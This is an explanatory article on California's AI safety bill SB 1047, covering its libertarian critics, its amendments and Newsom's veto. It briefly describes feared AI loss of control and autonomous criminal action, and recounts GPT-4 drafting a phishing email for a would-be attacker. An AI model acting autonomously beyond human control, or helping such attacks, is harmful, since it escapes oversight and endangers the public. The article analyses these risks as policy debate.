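# Libertarian critics of AI safety regulation and California's SB 1047

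## What SB 1047 proposed and who its libertarian critics were

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have placed safety duties on the companies that train the largest AI models. It was meant to prevent disasters on the scale of a biological attack or a crippled power grid. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. Both houses of the legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

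The bill's opponents included libertarian and free-market policy writers who thought fear of catastrophic AI was producing harmful laws, with SB 1047 as the main example. They argued that this fear led the bill's drafters to put duties on building models instead of on using them harmfully, and that those duties would have slowed innovation and suppressed open models, whose weights (the numbers that determine their behaviour) anyone can download and modify. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, made most of this argument, except the point about open models, in *California Rejects AI Regulatory Extremism*, a short article published the day after the veto. The institute wrote that the bill rested on "fears about hypothetical harms", treated the creation of powerful systems "as inherently risky", and "would have crippled America's broader AI capabilities".

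Public documents can largely settle what the drafters of SB 1047 feared and where they put the duties. The bill never took effect, so any account of its effect on innovation is an inference. Establishing one part of the claim also doesn't establish the others, since a legislature can act out of fear and still write a mild law, and a law on building models can cost little to comply with.

### The bill as introduced

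The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) is the first version of SB 1047, dated 7 February 2024. A later draft changed "Systems" to "Models". The bill would have imposed duties on developers of "covered models", and a model could qualify by compute or by performance.

Compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, and SB 1047 set its threshold at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The bill also regulated computing clusters with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations a second. Such a cluster would take 10^6 seconds, about eleven and a half days, to reach the threshold at full speed, and longer in practice because real clusters run well below their peak.

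A model trained with less compute still counted if one could reasonably expect "similar performance" from it on the benchmarks, or standard tests, commonly used for state-of-the-art models. Another clause covered models that fell short on a particular benchmark but were "of otherwise similar general capability", a phrase the bill did not define. Because training methods improve, a given level of performance gets cheaper over time, so a small company could eventually have met the performance threshold on a modest budget.

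The bill targeted "hazardous capabilities," which it defined as a covered model's ability to enable certain harms in a way that would be significantly harder without such a model. The harms were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; at least $500 million in damage, either from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model acting autonomously in ways that would break the Penal Code if a human did the same; and other threats of comparable severity. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned the model (trained it further on new data) to bring it out.

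The bill's central duty required developers to decide, before training a model, whether they could make a "positive safety determination". This meant that they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one. Developers had to leave a margin for safety and allow for later changes to the model, including the removal of its safeguards. They also had to incorporate all "covered guidance", which included guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, as well as industry best practice and standards generally recognised by academic and non-profit experts. A developer could make the determination more easily for a weaker model, if it would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model that already had a positive determination, or than a model outside the bill that clearly lacked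 hazardous capabilities.

A developer who reached a positive determination had to certify it to the state under penalty of perjury and explain its basis. A developer who could not reach one could still train the model, but under nine conditions. These included security against sophisticated attackers, a written safety protocol with tests that third parties could replicate, and the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the model and all its copies and derivative models on every machine in the "custody, control, or possession of a person". Because this duty was not limited to the developer's own machines, it was hard to reconcile with releasing the model's weights publicly. The ninth condition barred training if an "unreasonable risk" remained that someone, or the model itself, could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm.

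After training, the developer had to test the model's capabilities and had a second chance to make a positive determination. Without one, the developer had to put safeguards against misuse of the model and any derivative in place before release, and a senior officer had to sign a certificate of compliance every year. Developers of all covered models had to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

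The bill would have created the Frontier Model Division, an office within the state's Department of Technology, to review the certificates, issue guidance and accredit outside auditors. The division could have charged developers fees up to the reasonable cost of its work. The Attorney General would have enforced the law in court and could have sought penalties of up to 10 per cent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, and up to 30 per cent for a repeat violation. A judge could have ordered a model deleted only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety, but the financial penalties did not require either.

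The February text supports the critics' account of where the duties fell. Under it, a developer could break the law before its model existed, and be penalized even if nobody had been harmed. The rules on release concerned misuse, but they too applied to the developer rather than the person who misused the model.

### From introduction to veto

That text did not last. The legislative tracker LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists ten amended versions between March and August.

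| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces the bill |
| 20 March to 16 May | Five sets of amendments in the Senate |
| 21 May | Senate passes the bill, 32 to 1 |
| 5 and 20 June, 3 July | Amendments in the Assembly; a $100 million training cost becomes part of the definition of a covered model |
| 19 and 22 August | Last amendments; the final version holds developers to "reasonable care", the ordinary standard of negligence law |
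| 28 August | Assembly passes the bill, 48 to 16 |
| 29 August | Senate agrees to the Assembly's amendments |
| 9 September | The bill reaches the governor |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes it |

The Assembly count comes from the chamber's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), which names the sixteen members who voted no. Seven of them were Democrats, and two Republicans voted yes. The news site CalMatters (2024) reported the vote as 48 to 15 instead.

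Some of the changes bear directly on the critics' case, because an objection that was sound in February could be out of date by the summer. By April, in a version reposted as *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the drafters had replaced "require" with "authorize", so a developer could attempt the safety determination but apparently no longer had to. The performance test stayed in the bill longer. It still appears in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, but was gone by the middle of June. The text then before the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), covered a new model only if its training passed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power. It also limited the shutdown duty to derivatives that the developer controlled.

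### The sponsors and the risks they had in mind

In the California legislature, a bill's sponsors are outside organisations that work for its passage, while the legislator who carries it is called its author. SB 1047 had three sponsors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit best known for a one-sentence 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Encode Justice was a youth-led group campaigning on AI, and Economic Security California Action worked on economic policy. In a joint statement on the day of the veto, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), they called the decision a setback for responsible AI development around the world and noted that 32 of the 50 AI companies on a Forbes list were based in California.

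Misuse is one of two fears that recur in the record. The bill's opening findings warned that AI "not properly subject to human controls" might help people create weapons of mass destruction and cyberweapons. Wiener thought this danger was near. He told the San Francisco broadcaster KQED that people were already trying to cause such harms. For him, the question was whether large models would make those harms easier to cause.

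The other fear is loss of control, which the bill addressed through the shutdown duty and the clause on autonomous crime. The Assembly committee's staff put this fear more bluntly than the bill's text did, opening their June analysis with an open letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned of "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction". The staff called the bill a strong framework for oversight in the face of that risk and described its targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

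So fear did play a role in the bill, as the critics said. The bill was explicitly about catastrophe, and when it came to loss of control, even its supporters had in mind future systems that nobody had built. But the same staff judged the requirements "not onerous" because they applied only to very expensive models and broadly matched what developers already claimed to do.

### The libertarian critics and the other opponents

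Dean Ball criticised the bill within days of its introduction in *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. At the time he analysed state and local policy at the Hoover Institution, a public-policy institute at Stanford University, but he wrote the newsletter on his own behalf. Later in 2024 he moved to the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. Ball told readers that he liked Wiener for his work on housing, and that he was not a lawyer and might misread legal details. He also said he assumed that open models are good for the world on balance, for safety as well as for innovation, a premise he called important to his argument but not decisive. He concluded that the February text would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models", possibly across the United States.

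Adam Thierer is a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, where he covers emerging technology. In *America's AI future lies in the hands of California's governor*, the institute prefers to let technologies develop freely and to regulate "specific, concrete risks" as they come to light. After the veto, it pointed to agencies that already work this way, such as the Federal Aviation Administration for aircraft and the Food and Drug Administration for medicines, backed by lawsuits for damages.

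The Cato Institute is the most plainly libertarian of these organisations, and its stated principles are individual liberty, limited government, free markets and peace. The magazine Reason has a similar outlook. *AI Could Become the Next Victim of the 'Sacramento Effect'*, an article it published, argued that California's rules could hold back AI innovation nationwide. Companies often find it easier to follow those rules everywhere than to keep a separate standard for each state, so California's legislature ends up setting national policy. The article also argued that compliance would then be so expensive that only the largest firms could go on developing AI.

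Most of the opposition came from elsewhere. CalMatters named Google, Meta, OpenAI and numerous members of Congress, the best known of whom was Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic former Speaker of the House. Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, objected in a letter to lawmakers that the bill relied "on standards that do not exist" (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2024). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li also campaigned against the bill. Think tanks of other kinds opposed it too. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation showed its preference for national rules in the title of *California's Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024).

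These camps cited one another. R Street quoted Pelosi with approval, and *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a page by the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, lists R Street among the bill's opponents. But Google and Meta had models to sell, and a member of Congress might want Washington to write the same rules. The libertarians' distinctive argument was about who should have to prove what before anyone builds a new technology.

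### The precautionary principle and permissionless innovation

The precautionary principle holds that the law should restrict a new activity until someone has shown it to be safe. Permissionless innovation is the opposite default, and Thierer is its best-known advocate. In his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argued that people should be free to try new technologies and business models without asking first, unless someone can make a compelling case that serious harm would follow. In a passage that R Street reposted in *Applying the Precautionary Principle to AI Will Kill Tech Progress*, he applied this idea to AI, writing that the law should treat new algorithms as "innocent until proven guilty" and act on "actual evidence of harm". He considered SB 1047, with its new agency and its power over advanced systems, an egregious case of the precautionary principle.

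Thierer's main evidence is the history of the internet. In the 1990s the United States chose not to license online services the way it licensed broadcasters. Congress shielded websites in 1996 from most liability for what their users posted, and the Clinton administration declared in 1997 that the private sector should lead in electronic commerce. American companies went on to dominate the industry, while Europe, with its heavier rules, produced few rivals of their size. Thierer attributes much of the American success to this light regulation. He has since made the argument to Congress, warning in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* that the states were importing "European-style technocratic regulatory policies".

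The history is suggestive, but it cannot isolate the cause he picks out, because America also had deeper venture capital and a single large market in one language. The kind of harm at stake is a harder problem. When an early website failed, its users could recover and legislators could learn from the failure, but evidence of a mass-casualty weapon may come only after people have died. Thierer's rule allows an exception for a compelling case of serious harm. *The high price of regulating AI*, carried by R Street, summarizes the exception as a "concrete, near-term threat". His dispute with Wiener is therefore about whether a forecast of what the next models will be able to do can count as such a threat.

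Ball charged that the bill would "apply the precautionary principle to all AI development". This is partly right as a description of the February text, since the developer carried the burden of proof before training, when there was no model yet to test. But the bill applied only to covered models. It also let a developer who failed to show that a model was safe build it under the nine conditions, provided there was no "unreasonable risk", whereas a strict precautionary rule would have stopped the work.

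## The case against the first versions, and the replies, February to July 2024

Most of the argument in the spring and summer of 2024 was about particular clauses. Critics objected that no developer could certify a general-purpose tool as safe, and that developers could go to prison for an honest mistake. They also warned that developers of open models would be responsible for what strangers did to those models, and that the thresholds would eventually cover small firms. While this debate went on, the drafters narrowed the bill in early June, and an Assembly committee rewrote much of it two weeks later.

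### Certifying a general-purpose tool

Under the February text, a developer who wanted a positive safety determination had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability. In Hyperdimensional, Ball asked how anyone could do that for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, when so much depends on how well other people have secured it. In his example, a hacker with poor English tells a language model that he is the IT director of a wastewater treatment plant and needs all employees to reset their passwords. The model writes a polished email, and the hacker adds a malicious link and forges the sender's address. When Ball tried this on GPT-4, it produced the email, and nothing in the request revealed the attack. He compared the bill's standard to asking Apple to guarantee that nobody would ever do serious harm with a MacBook it had not yet built.

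Ball's example does not meet the definitions in the February version of the bill. A wastewater plant would probably count as critical infrastructure, since the term included systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on public health. But a cyberattack counted only if it caused at least $500 million in damage, in one incident or several related ones. One stolen password at one plant falls far short of that, although a campaign against hundreds of plants might reach it. The harm also had to be "significantly more difficult" to cause without a covered model. Ball thought GPT-4 might fall below the compute threshold, and the staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later put the most advanced models of the time at roughly a tenth of it. If a model outside the bill could already write the email, a covered model would make the attack little easier.

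Ball's broader point is stronger than his example. Developers would make the determination before training, when, he noted, they can forecast a model's benchmark scores fairly well but not each specific capability. The California Chamber of Commerce, in a passage the committee's staff quoted, called this a "perpetual catch-22" that would stop companies from training frontier models altogether. That was an overstatement, because a developer without a determination could still train a model under the bill's other conditions and test it afterwards.

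Wiener replied that the bill required much less than proof. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, Wiener (2024) wrote in May that developers had to take reasonable steps to "mitigate (not eliminate)" catastrophic risk, and that many of them already ran the necessary tests. Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, reported a similar argument from Dan Hendrycks, who leads the Center for AI Safety. He said most companies were already testing to comply with President Biden's executive order on AI, and the bill would write into law requirements that a later president could otherwise rescind.

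In early June the drafters also softened the wording, replacing "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "provide reasonable assurance" and adding a definition under which this did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". In *Lies and deception*, the journalist Garrison Lovely cited that definition to rebut a claim by Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) that developers would have to prove their models could not possibly be put to hazardous use. He was right about the text as it stood when the firm made the claim, but wrong to add that the bill had "only ever" asked for reasonable assurance, since the determination had carried the stricter wording until June.

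Two weeks later the Assembly committee removed the determination, by then called the "limited duty exemption". Its staff agreed with the critics that it was confusing to ask developers to assess a model "before it exists". They also saw little sense in fully exempting some models from a bill that treated all models above a certain size as risky. From then on every developer of a covered model had to write a safety protocol before training and assess the finished model before releasing it. This removed the certificate Ball had thought impossible, but it also removed an exemption that some developers could have claimed easily. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, had defended the exemption in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* because a company whose model was less capable than others already known to be harmless only had to point this out.

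The committee also dropped the "significantly more difficult" clause. Mowshowitz had objected that it compared a model with a world in which nobody had any covered model, a baseline that would look absurd once such models were common. The staff had the opposite worry, that the clause might exclude too much, such as stabbings by a robot, because its maker could have used a knife just as easily. They replaced it with an exclusion for harms that came from information "otherwise publicly accessible", and admitted that this solution was imperfect. A freshly written phishing email is not obviously public information, so Ball's example worked slightly better against the June text than against the one he was criticising, though the $500 million floor was still an obstacle.

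### Perjury and the honest mistake

Ball wrote that a developer who was wrong about a model's safety "would be guilty of a felony". Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, told founders that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". An extract that the R Street Institute posted from an article on Thierer's work went further, saying that developers would face criminal penalties if someone else used their model for nefarious purposes.

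No version of the bill made developers criminally liable for other people's misuse of their models. In February the penalty of perjury applied only to the certificate that accompanied a positive safety determination. By the middle of April it also applied to the annual certificate of compliance. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* explains that to prove perjury in California, prosecutors must show that the defendant wilfully declared something true while knowing it was false. Wiener (2024) made the same point on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*: "Incorrect predictions about a model's performance are not perjury."

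The April text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) treated a developer who wrongly claimed the exemption in good faith as compliant. The developer had to report the error within 30 days of finishing training and stop operating the model until it met the other requirements. The June rewrite deleted this clause along with the exemption, but kept the penalty of perjury for false certificates of compliance. Those certificates had to set out the critical harms the model might cause and explain how the signing officer had checked that the company was complying.

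Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported a more careful version of the objection. A critic named Lengerich, who had discussed the bill with Wiener's office, said that perjury makes sense for "retrospective statements" but fits badly with a judgement about what a general-purpose technology might do in future. He had a point about forecasts, but a prosecutor would also find it very hard to prove that someone had lied in one. The rule was more likely to affect what developers did before anyone went to court. From the New World's *Block SB 1047* described developers as having to either risk a felony by claiming the exemption or spend months or years on paperwork, and a nervous general counsel might well have chosen the paperwork. The same article quoted the Senate Appropriations Committee's estimate that the wider perjury rule would cost counties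 "hundreds of thousands of dollars" in incarceration. That figure implies some convictions, but it is not evidence that honest people would be among those convicted.

Wiener overstated the limits on civil liability in his July letter, which claimed that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". According to the Assembly committee's summary, the civil penalties still did not depend on harm, and in May Wiener had mentioned the power to act on an imminent threat.

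So no version of the bill could have sent anyone to prison for an honest mistake. The drafters removed the perjury clause anyway in August, leaving civil penalties for false statements. Reason's *California's AI Bill Threatens To Derail Open-Source Innovation*, published that month before the Assembly vote, still quoted the clause from the earlier text.

### Open models and other people's changes

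Critics said companies would keep their weights private if developers had to answer for changes made by strangers. The amendments treated the duty to be able to shut a model down differently from the duty to guard against harm from derivative models.

| Version | Copies the developer must be able to shut down | Changes that remain the original developer's concern |
|---|---|---|
| February | Those in the possession of "a person" | Any modified copy |
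| 5 June | Those held by the original developer or a computing cluster's operator | Fine-tuning with up to 25 per cent of the original training compute |
| 20 June | Those the developer controls | Fine-tuning with less than 3×10^25 operations |
| August | Those the developer controls | The same, with a $10 million cost line added |

The shutdown objection was reasonable in February, but an amendment had removed its basis by late June. Wiener maintained that the duty had never extended to copies outside the developer's control and that the amendment only made this "crystal clear", though the February wording had not made it clear. Mowshowitz had read the wording as Wiener did, but he thought the clarification exposed a weakness in the bill. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, so the duty now exempted the models hardest to stop in an emergency. He regarded that as a concession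 to open models at the expense of safety.

The R Street Institute's *New California AI bill threatens to cripple U.S. innovation*, which describes the bill after the June amendments, claimed that developers would have to build in a "kill switch" that the Frontier Model Division could use "in its sole discretion" on models and their derivatives. This is wrong, because the February and June texts both list the division's powers, and shutting down models is not among them. The bill required developers to be able to carry out a shutdown and to write down when they would do so. Only a court could order one, in a case brought by the Attorney General. The closest clause to R Street's claim required the division to issue guidance on AI emergencies, including actions the governor might order after declaring one.

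The critics' best case was against the duty concerning derivatives. Even after June, a developer had to use reasonable safeguards to prevent derivatives from causing critical harm, and could not release a model if it or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk. Both rules also covered copies the developer did not control. Responsibility passed to the person doing the fine-tuning only if the fine-tuning used more than a threshold amount of compute, which was close to a third of the amount that made a new model subject to the bill.

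The committee's own staff doubted that developers could meet this standard and wrote, "It is not clear that this is possible." Leaked specifications suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Yet by OpenAI's account, fine-tuning began to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, which the staff put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or about one part in 65 million of the original data. A stranger could therefore have altered a model substantially while staying far below the line, and the original developer would still have had to plan for it. The staff's remedy was to let the division adjust the line from 2027.

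The $10 million test did not solve this problem either. Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, explains that anyone who spent less than that on fine-tuning had no duties under the bill. This helped startups that adapted other companies' models, but the company that released the original still had to account for these cheap modifications.

Reason argued that this would take "superhuman foresight" and called the bill a "death knell to open-source AI development". R Street gave the example of a criminal who trains a harmless open model to spread malware, for which its creators could be fined up to 30 per cent of the model's development cost. Both exaggerated, because the bill required reasonable safeguards, the malware would have had to contribute to a critical harm, and the 30 per cent maximum applied only to repeat violations. Most open models were also far too small to be covered. But Understanding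 AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* pointed out that many startups build on the largest open models because they cannot afford to train their own. If Meta, for example, had stopped releasing its biggest models, firms with no duties under the bill would still have lost access to them.

The International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024), which R Street Institute staff also published, argued in June that open models had been essential to safety research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It asked Wiener to change the bill substantially or withdraw it. In his July letter, Wiener offered open-source developers an advisory committee and a seat on the board overseeing the division, which would have given them a say without changing their duties.

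Mowshowitz argued more directly that if any fine-tuning ended the original developer's responsibility, there would be no rules on open models, because others can so easily undo the safeguards. This was the central disagreement, and no redrafting could have removed it. If reasonable safeguards for a very dangerous model include not publishing its weights, the bill would have restricted the open release of frontier models, as the critics said, and its supporters would have wanted it to. Wiener thought this was some way off, since even the next generation of models would probably lack capabilities that dangerous.

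### Whom the thresholds would catch

Ball's objection to the thresholds was sound when he made it. He pointed out that almost every week, small open models were matching GPT-3.5, the state of the art in 2022, at a fraction of its size, so startups could soon have met the February bill's performance test. By April the drafters had tied the test to the performance of a model trained with the threshold amount of compute "in 2024". This stopped the standard from rising with the state of the art, but did not help startups that could match a 2024 model cheaply a few years later. In May, Wiener acknowledged that some people had raised this concern in good faith and said he was looking at changes.

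The amendments of 5 June replaced the performance test with the $100 million cost test, which used average cloud prices when training began. The bill now covered a new model only if it met both this test and the compute threshold.

A rough calculation shows how the two tests interact. If a chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10^26 operations take 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. The training run costs about $139 million, so the model is covered. At half the rental price, the same run costs about $69 million and the model is exempt.

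| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Compute a model needs to be covered |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $139 million | 10^26 |
| $1.44 | $100 million | 10^26 |
| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.44×10^26 |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.88×10^26 |

The crossover was already close. Mowshowitz cited a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, that 10^26 operations would cost $70 million, or $110 million on older chips. "Effectively, the 10^26 requirement is dead," he wrote. He disliked this because the law would now loosen as models became cheaper to train, whereas before it would have tightened. The Assembly committee's staff also noted that if cheaper models proved capable of critical harms, the legislature would have to pass another law to cover them.

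R Street nonetheless predicted that as computing became more affordable, "an increasing number of smaller companies" would come under the bill. For companies training new models, the cost test would have had the opposite effect, because falling prices would have brought models below the $100 million threshold. Daniel Jeffries, the head of an AI startup, told Goldman that officials "could move the threshold up or down". They could have changed the compute thresholds from 2027, but the bill itself fixed the $100 million test.

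R Street's prediction fit one part of the bill. The June threshold for fine-tuning was 3×10^25 operations, with no cost test. That is about $42 million at the prices above, and the figure would have fallen with the price of chips, so the bill could gradually have covered smaller firms. In August, the $10 million test removed most of that possibility. A spending test also applies whether or not the spender is a large business. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, told Goldman that public bodies, philanthropies and coalitions of researchers train models too.

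After June, the claim that the bill would directly burden ordinary startups was hard to defend. Andreessen Horowitz still opposed the bill, and in *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a reply to Wiener dated 2 August, it predicted "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" for a competitive industry.

Reason's article on the "Sacramento Effect" warned about the compliance costs of state technology regulation as a whole, with Colorado's AI law and California's privacy rules among its examples, but did not examine the clauses of SB 1047. The Cato Institute's general principles support the same concern, but a worry about state regulation cannot show that a particular threshold was set wrongly.

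Y Combinator had warned that companies would leave California to escape the law. Wiener replied that moving would achieve nothing, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it had its headquarters. This was a good answer to that warning, but it also helped Reason's case by confirming the bill's national reach.

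## The amended bill and Newsom's veto, August to October 2024

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and would have been regulated by SB 1047, had a large influence on the bill's last major rewrite. On 23 July 2024 it wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, offering its support only if legislators changed the bill substantially. Anthropic (2024) objected above all to "pre-harm enforcement", meaning the state's power to sue a developer over the quality of its safety work when nothing had gone wrong. The company argued that nobody yet knew what good safety work consisted of. Its own safety policy was less than a year old, and first applying it to a product launch had exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic said that officials who wrote standards at that stage might get them wrong.

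Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Any company that spent more than $100 million to train a model would have to publish a safety plan, but could decide for itself what to put in it. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if the company had no plan, failed to follow it, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, the company would share liability if its plan had fallen short of best practice in a way that contributed to the damage, even if someone else had misused the model.

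The letter also contained an answer to Ball's comparison of an AI model with a MacBook. Anthropic agreed that courts should not blame a laptop's maker for an attack that a terrorist used the laptop to plan, because the maker has no realistic way to prevent such use. But developers can in principle train an AI system to avoid destructive behaviour, so in Anthropic's view they have a duty to investigate catastrophic uses and take reasonable measures against them. The argument is weaker for open models, since anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards with further training.

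### The August amendments

Wiener accepted many of these proposals in mid-August. Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

| Subject | Bill in July | Anthropic's request | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | "Reasonable care", judged after a catastrophe | "Reasonable care", before and after harm |
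| Safety plan | Sent to the Frontier Model Division | Published, with redactions | Published, with redactions |
| Oversight | The Division, under a five-member board | No new agency | An existing agency, under a nine-member Board of Frontier Models |
| Lawsuits before harm | Penalties without harm | Only over plans, false statements or imminent catastrophe | Penalties only for imminent risk; court orders still available |
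| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |

The change from assurance to care meant that the bill would judge the developer's conduct rather than the model itself. A company that tested thoroughly and still missed a danger could have met the new standard. Calvin explained that models can behave unexpectedly and that nobody can foresee every harm. The quality of the safety plan became one factor in judging whether a developer had taken enough care.

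People disagreed about how much the amended bill added to existing law. Kohler and Klaus (2024) argued in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that developers already owed reasonable care under tort law, the law of compensation for harm. In their view, the bill mainly clarified what that duty involved and gave the state power to seek penalties and court orders against companies that refused to test.

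Ball disputed this in The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*, a podcast debate with Calvin shortly before the Assembly vote. He pointed out that negligence suits against software makers rarely succeed and that many software licences disclaim liability. Courts might have treated AI the same way, he argued, but the bill would have made liability "a certainty". Calvin replied that a licence binds only the people who accept it, so it would not bind a bank hacked with a model's help. But he granted that few such suits had succeeded, which supports Ball's view that the final bill did more than restate the law. It would have settled a question that developers could still have contested in court.

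The version that went to the governor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), also required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2026. The Government Operations Agency, which took over the Division's main tasks, would have written binding rules for those auditors. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) worried that the agency might shape safety standards through these rules, because auditors would check compliance with the whole bill, including its language on reasonable care. The company also disliked the Attorney General's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred. It still judged that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain.

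### Ball's remaining objections

Ball had found Anthropic's July letter sensible and hoped for a compromise. In *SB 1047 Is Amended*, published in Hyperdimensional, he concluded that his main criticisms still stood.

He complained that the bill required developers to meet standards that did not exist. He wrote that nearly all models could be tricked into giving "precise instructions" for a cyberattack, depending on how a court read that phrase. He did not mention the bill's minimum damage threshold or its exclusion for public information, which the August text limited to what an ordinary person could reasonably find. His complaint about reasonable care was better founded, because a developer could not know in advance how much testing a court would consider enough. He feared that the result would amount to strict liability, under which a developer is liable however careful it has been. By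 October he had softened on this. On the Lawfare podcast *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024), he said that comparing a company's published plan with those of its peers would have helped clarify the standard.

Ball also thought the Division survived "in all but name". Its successor's safety guidelines would not be binding, but he expected them to become rules in practice. He predicted that lawyers, teachers, doctors and public employees, whose work AI threatens, would press the regulator to restrict the technology to protect themselves. In the debate with Calvin, he also described the opposite danger, that officials might publish bland guidance, companies would follow it as a formality, and everyone would miss the real threat. He acknowledged in the same debate that the amendments had significantly reduced his worries about political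 pressure.

Those worries had their firmest basis in the audit rules, which were binding. Ball imagined the agency requiring auditors to inspect how customers used a model, which the developer of an open model could not show them. Calvin said the rules would cover only how to conduct a fair audit. Ball's example would have required a broad reading of that purpose, and he admitted he had not thought the example through in detail.

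His central argument, which did not depend on any of these clauses, was that even a slight weakening of permissionless innovation and broad waivers of liability needed strong evidence that the benefits justified it. The software industry had grown up with both, he wrote, and SB 1047 would weaken them, if only slightly. He asked readers to imagine a similar law in 1984, when Apple launched the Macintosh, that made manufacturers responsible for any major harm people did with a computer. This overstated the final bill, which penalised a lack of reasonable care and covered only the largest models, but most readers would probably agree that such a law would have damaged the computer industry.

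Ball conceded that a law like SB 1047, "particularly as amended", would be "among the lightest touch ways of mitigating foreseeable harms" if AI became so dangerous that releasing it without government-mandated testing was irresponsible, and a company such as Meta published the weights anyway. He did not believe these conditions had been met. He considered a warning from Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who supported the bill, to be some evidence but nowhere near enough, and promised to update his views if better evidence appeared.

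### Whether to wait for evidence

In their podcast debate, Calvin replied with an analogy to a new virus. When nobody knows whether a virus will spread, he argued, shutting down society would be excessive, but starting work on a vaccine is sensible. If the virus does spread exponentially, a government that waits until the danger is obvious will have waited far too long. He thought the amended bill resembled the vaccine because its costs were small if the danger never came, since developers would then have no catastrophic damage to pay for.

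Ball doubted that the downsides would be so small. Even if AI progress slowed and the models turned out to be ordinary software, he argued, an ambitious California prosecutor could bring a novel case after a cyberattack, with only partial evidence of how the attacker had used a model. One judge's poor ruling could then set the national standard. Ball also trusted Congress to act in time. If OpenAI's next model did something that scared people, he said, "Facts will change this conversation."

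Calvin also expected Congress to act, but badly. He predicted something like the Patriot Act, with a few national security officials making rushed decisions in private, whereas SB 1047 had gone through months of public debate. Ball agreed that this was "the major trade off" of his approach. The third guest, Steve Newman, was less confident that legislators would act at all, because governments had neglected cheap preparations for the next pandemic even after Covid-19. But Covid-19 had shown Ball how fast and how radically the American government could move.

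Ball would have accepted a frightening demonstration, short of a catastrophe, as grounds for regulation. He and Calvin therefore disagreed about whether such a warning would come early enough, and Calvin had the stronger argument insofar as warnings depend on someone looking for them. The amended bill would have required developers to test their models and publish their safety plans and audit reports. After the veto, Ball told Lawfare that AI companies knew far more than he did about where capabilities were heading, and that transparency should come before other regulation. The testing and publication requirements would have helped produce the evidence he wanted, though they do not answer his concern about the liability rules.

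### What Newsom's message said

In his veto message to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The libertarian critics had feared that the bill's threshold would cover too many companies, but Newsom's argument, taken literally, implied that the law should cover more models.

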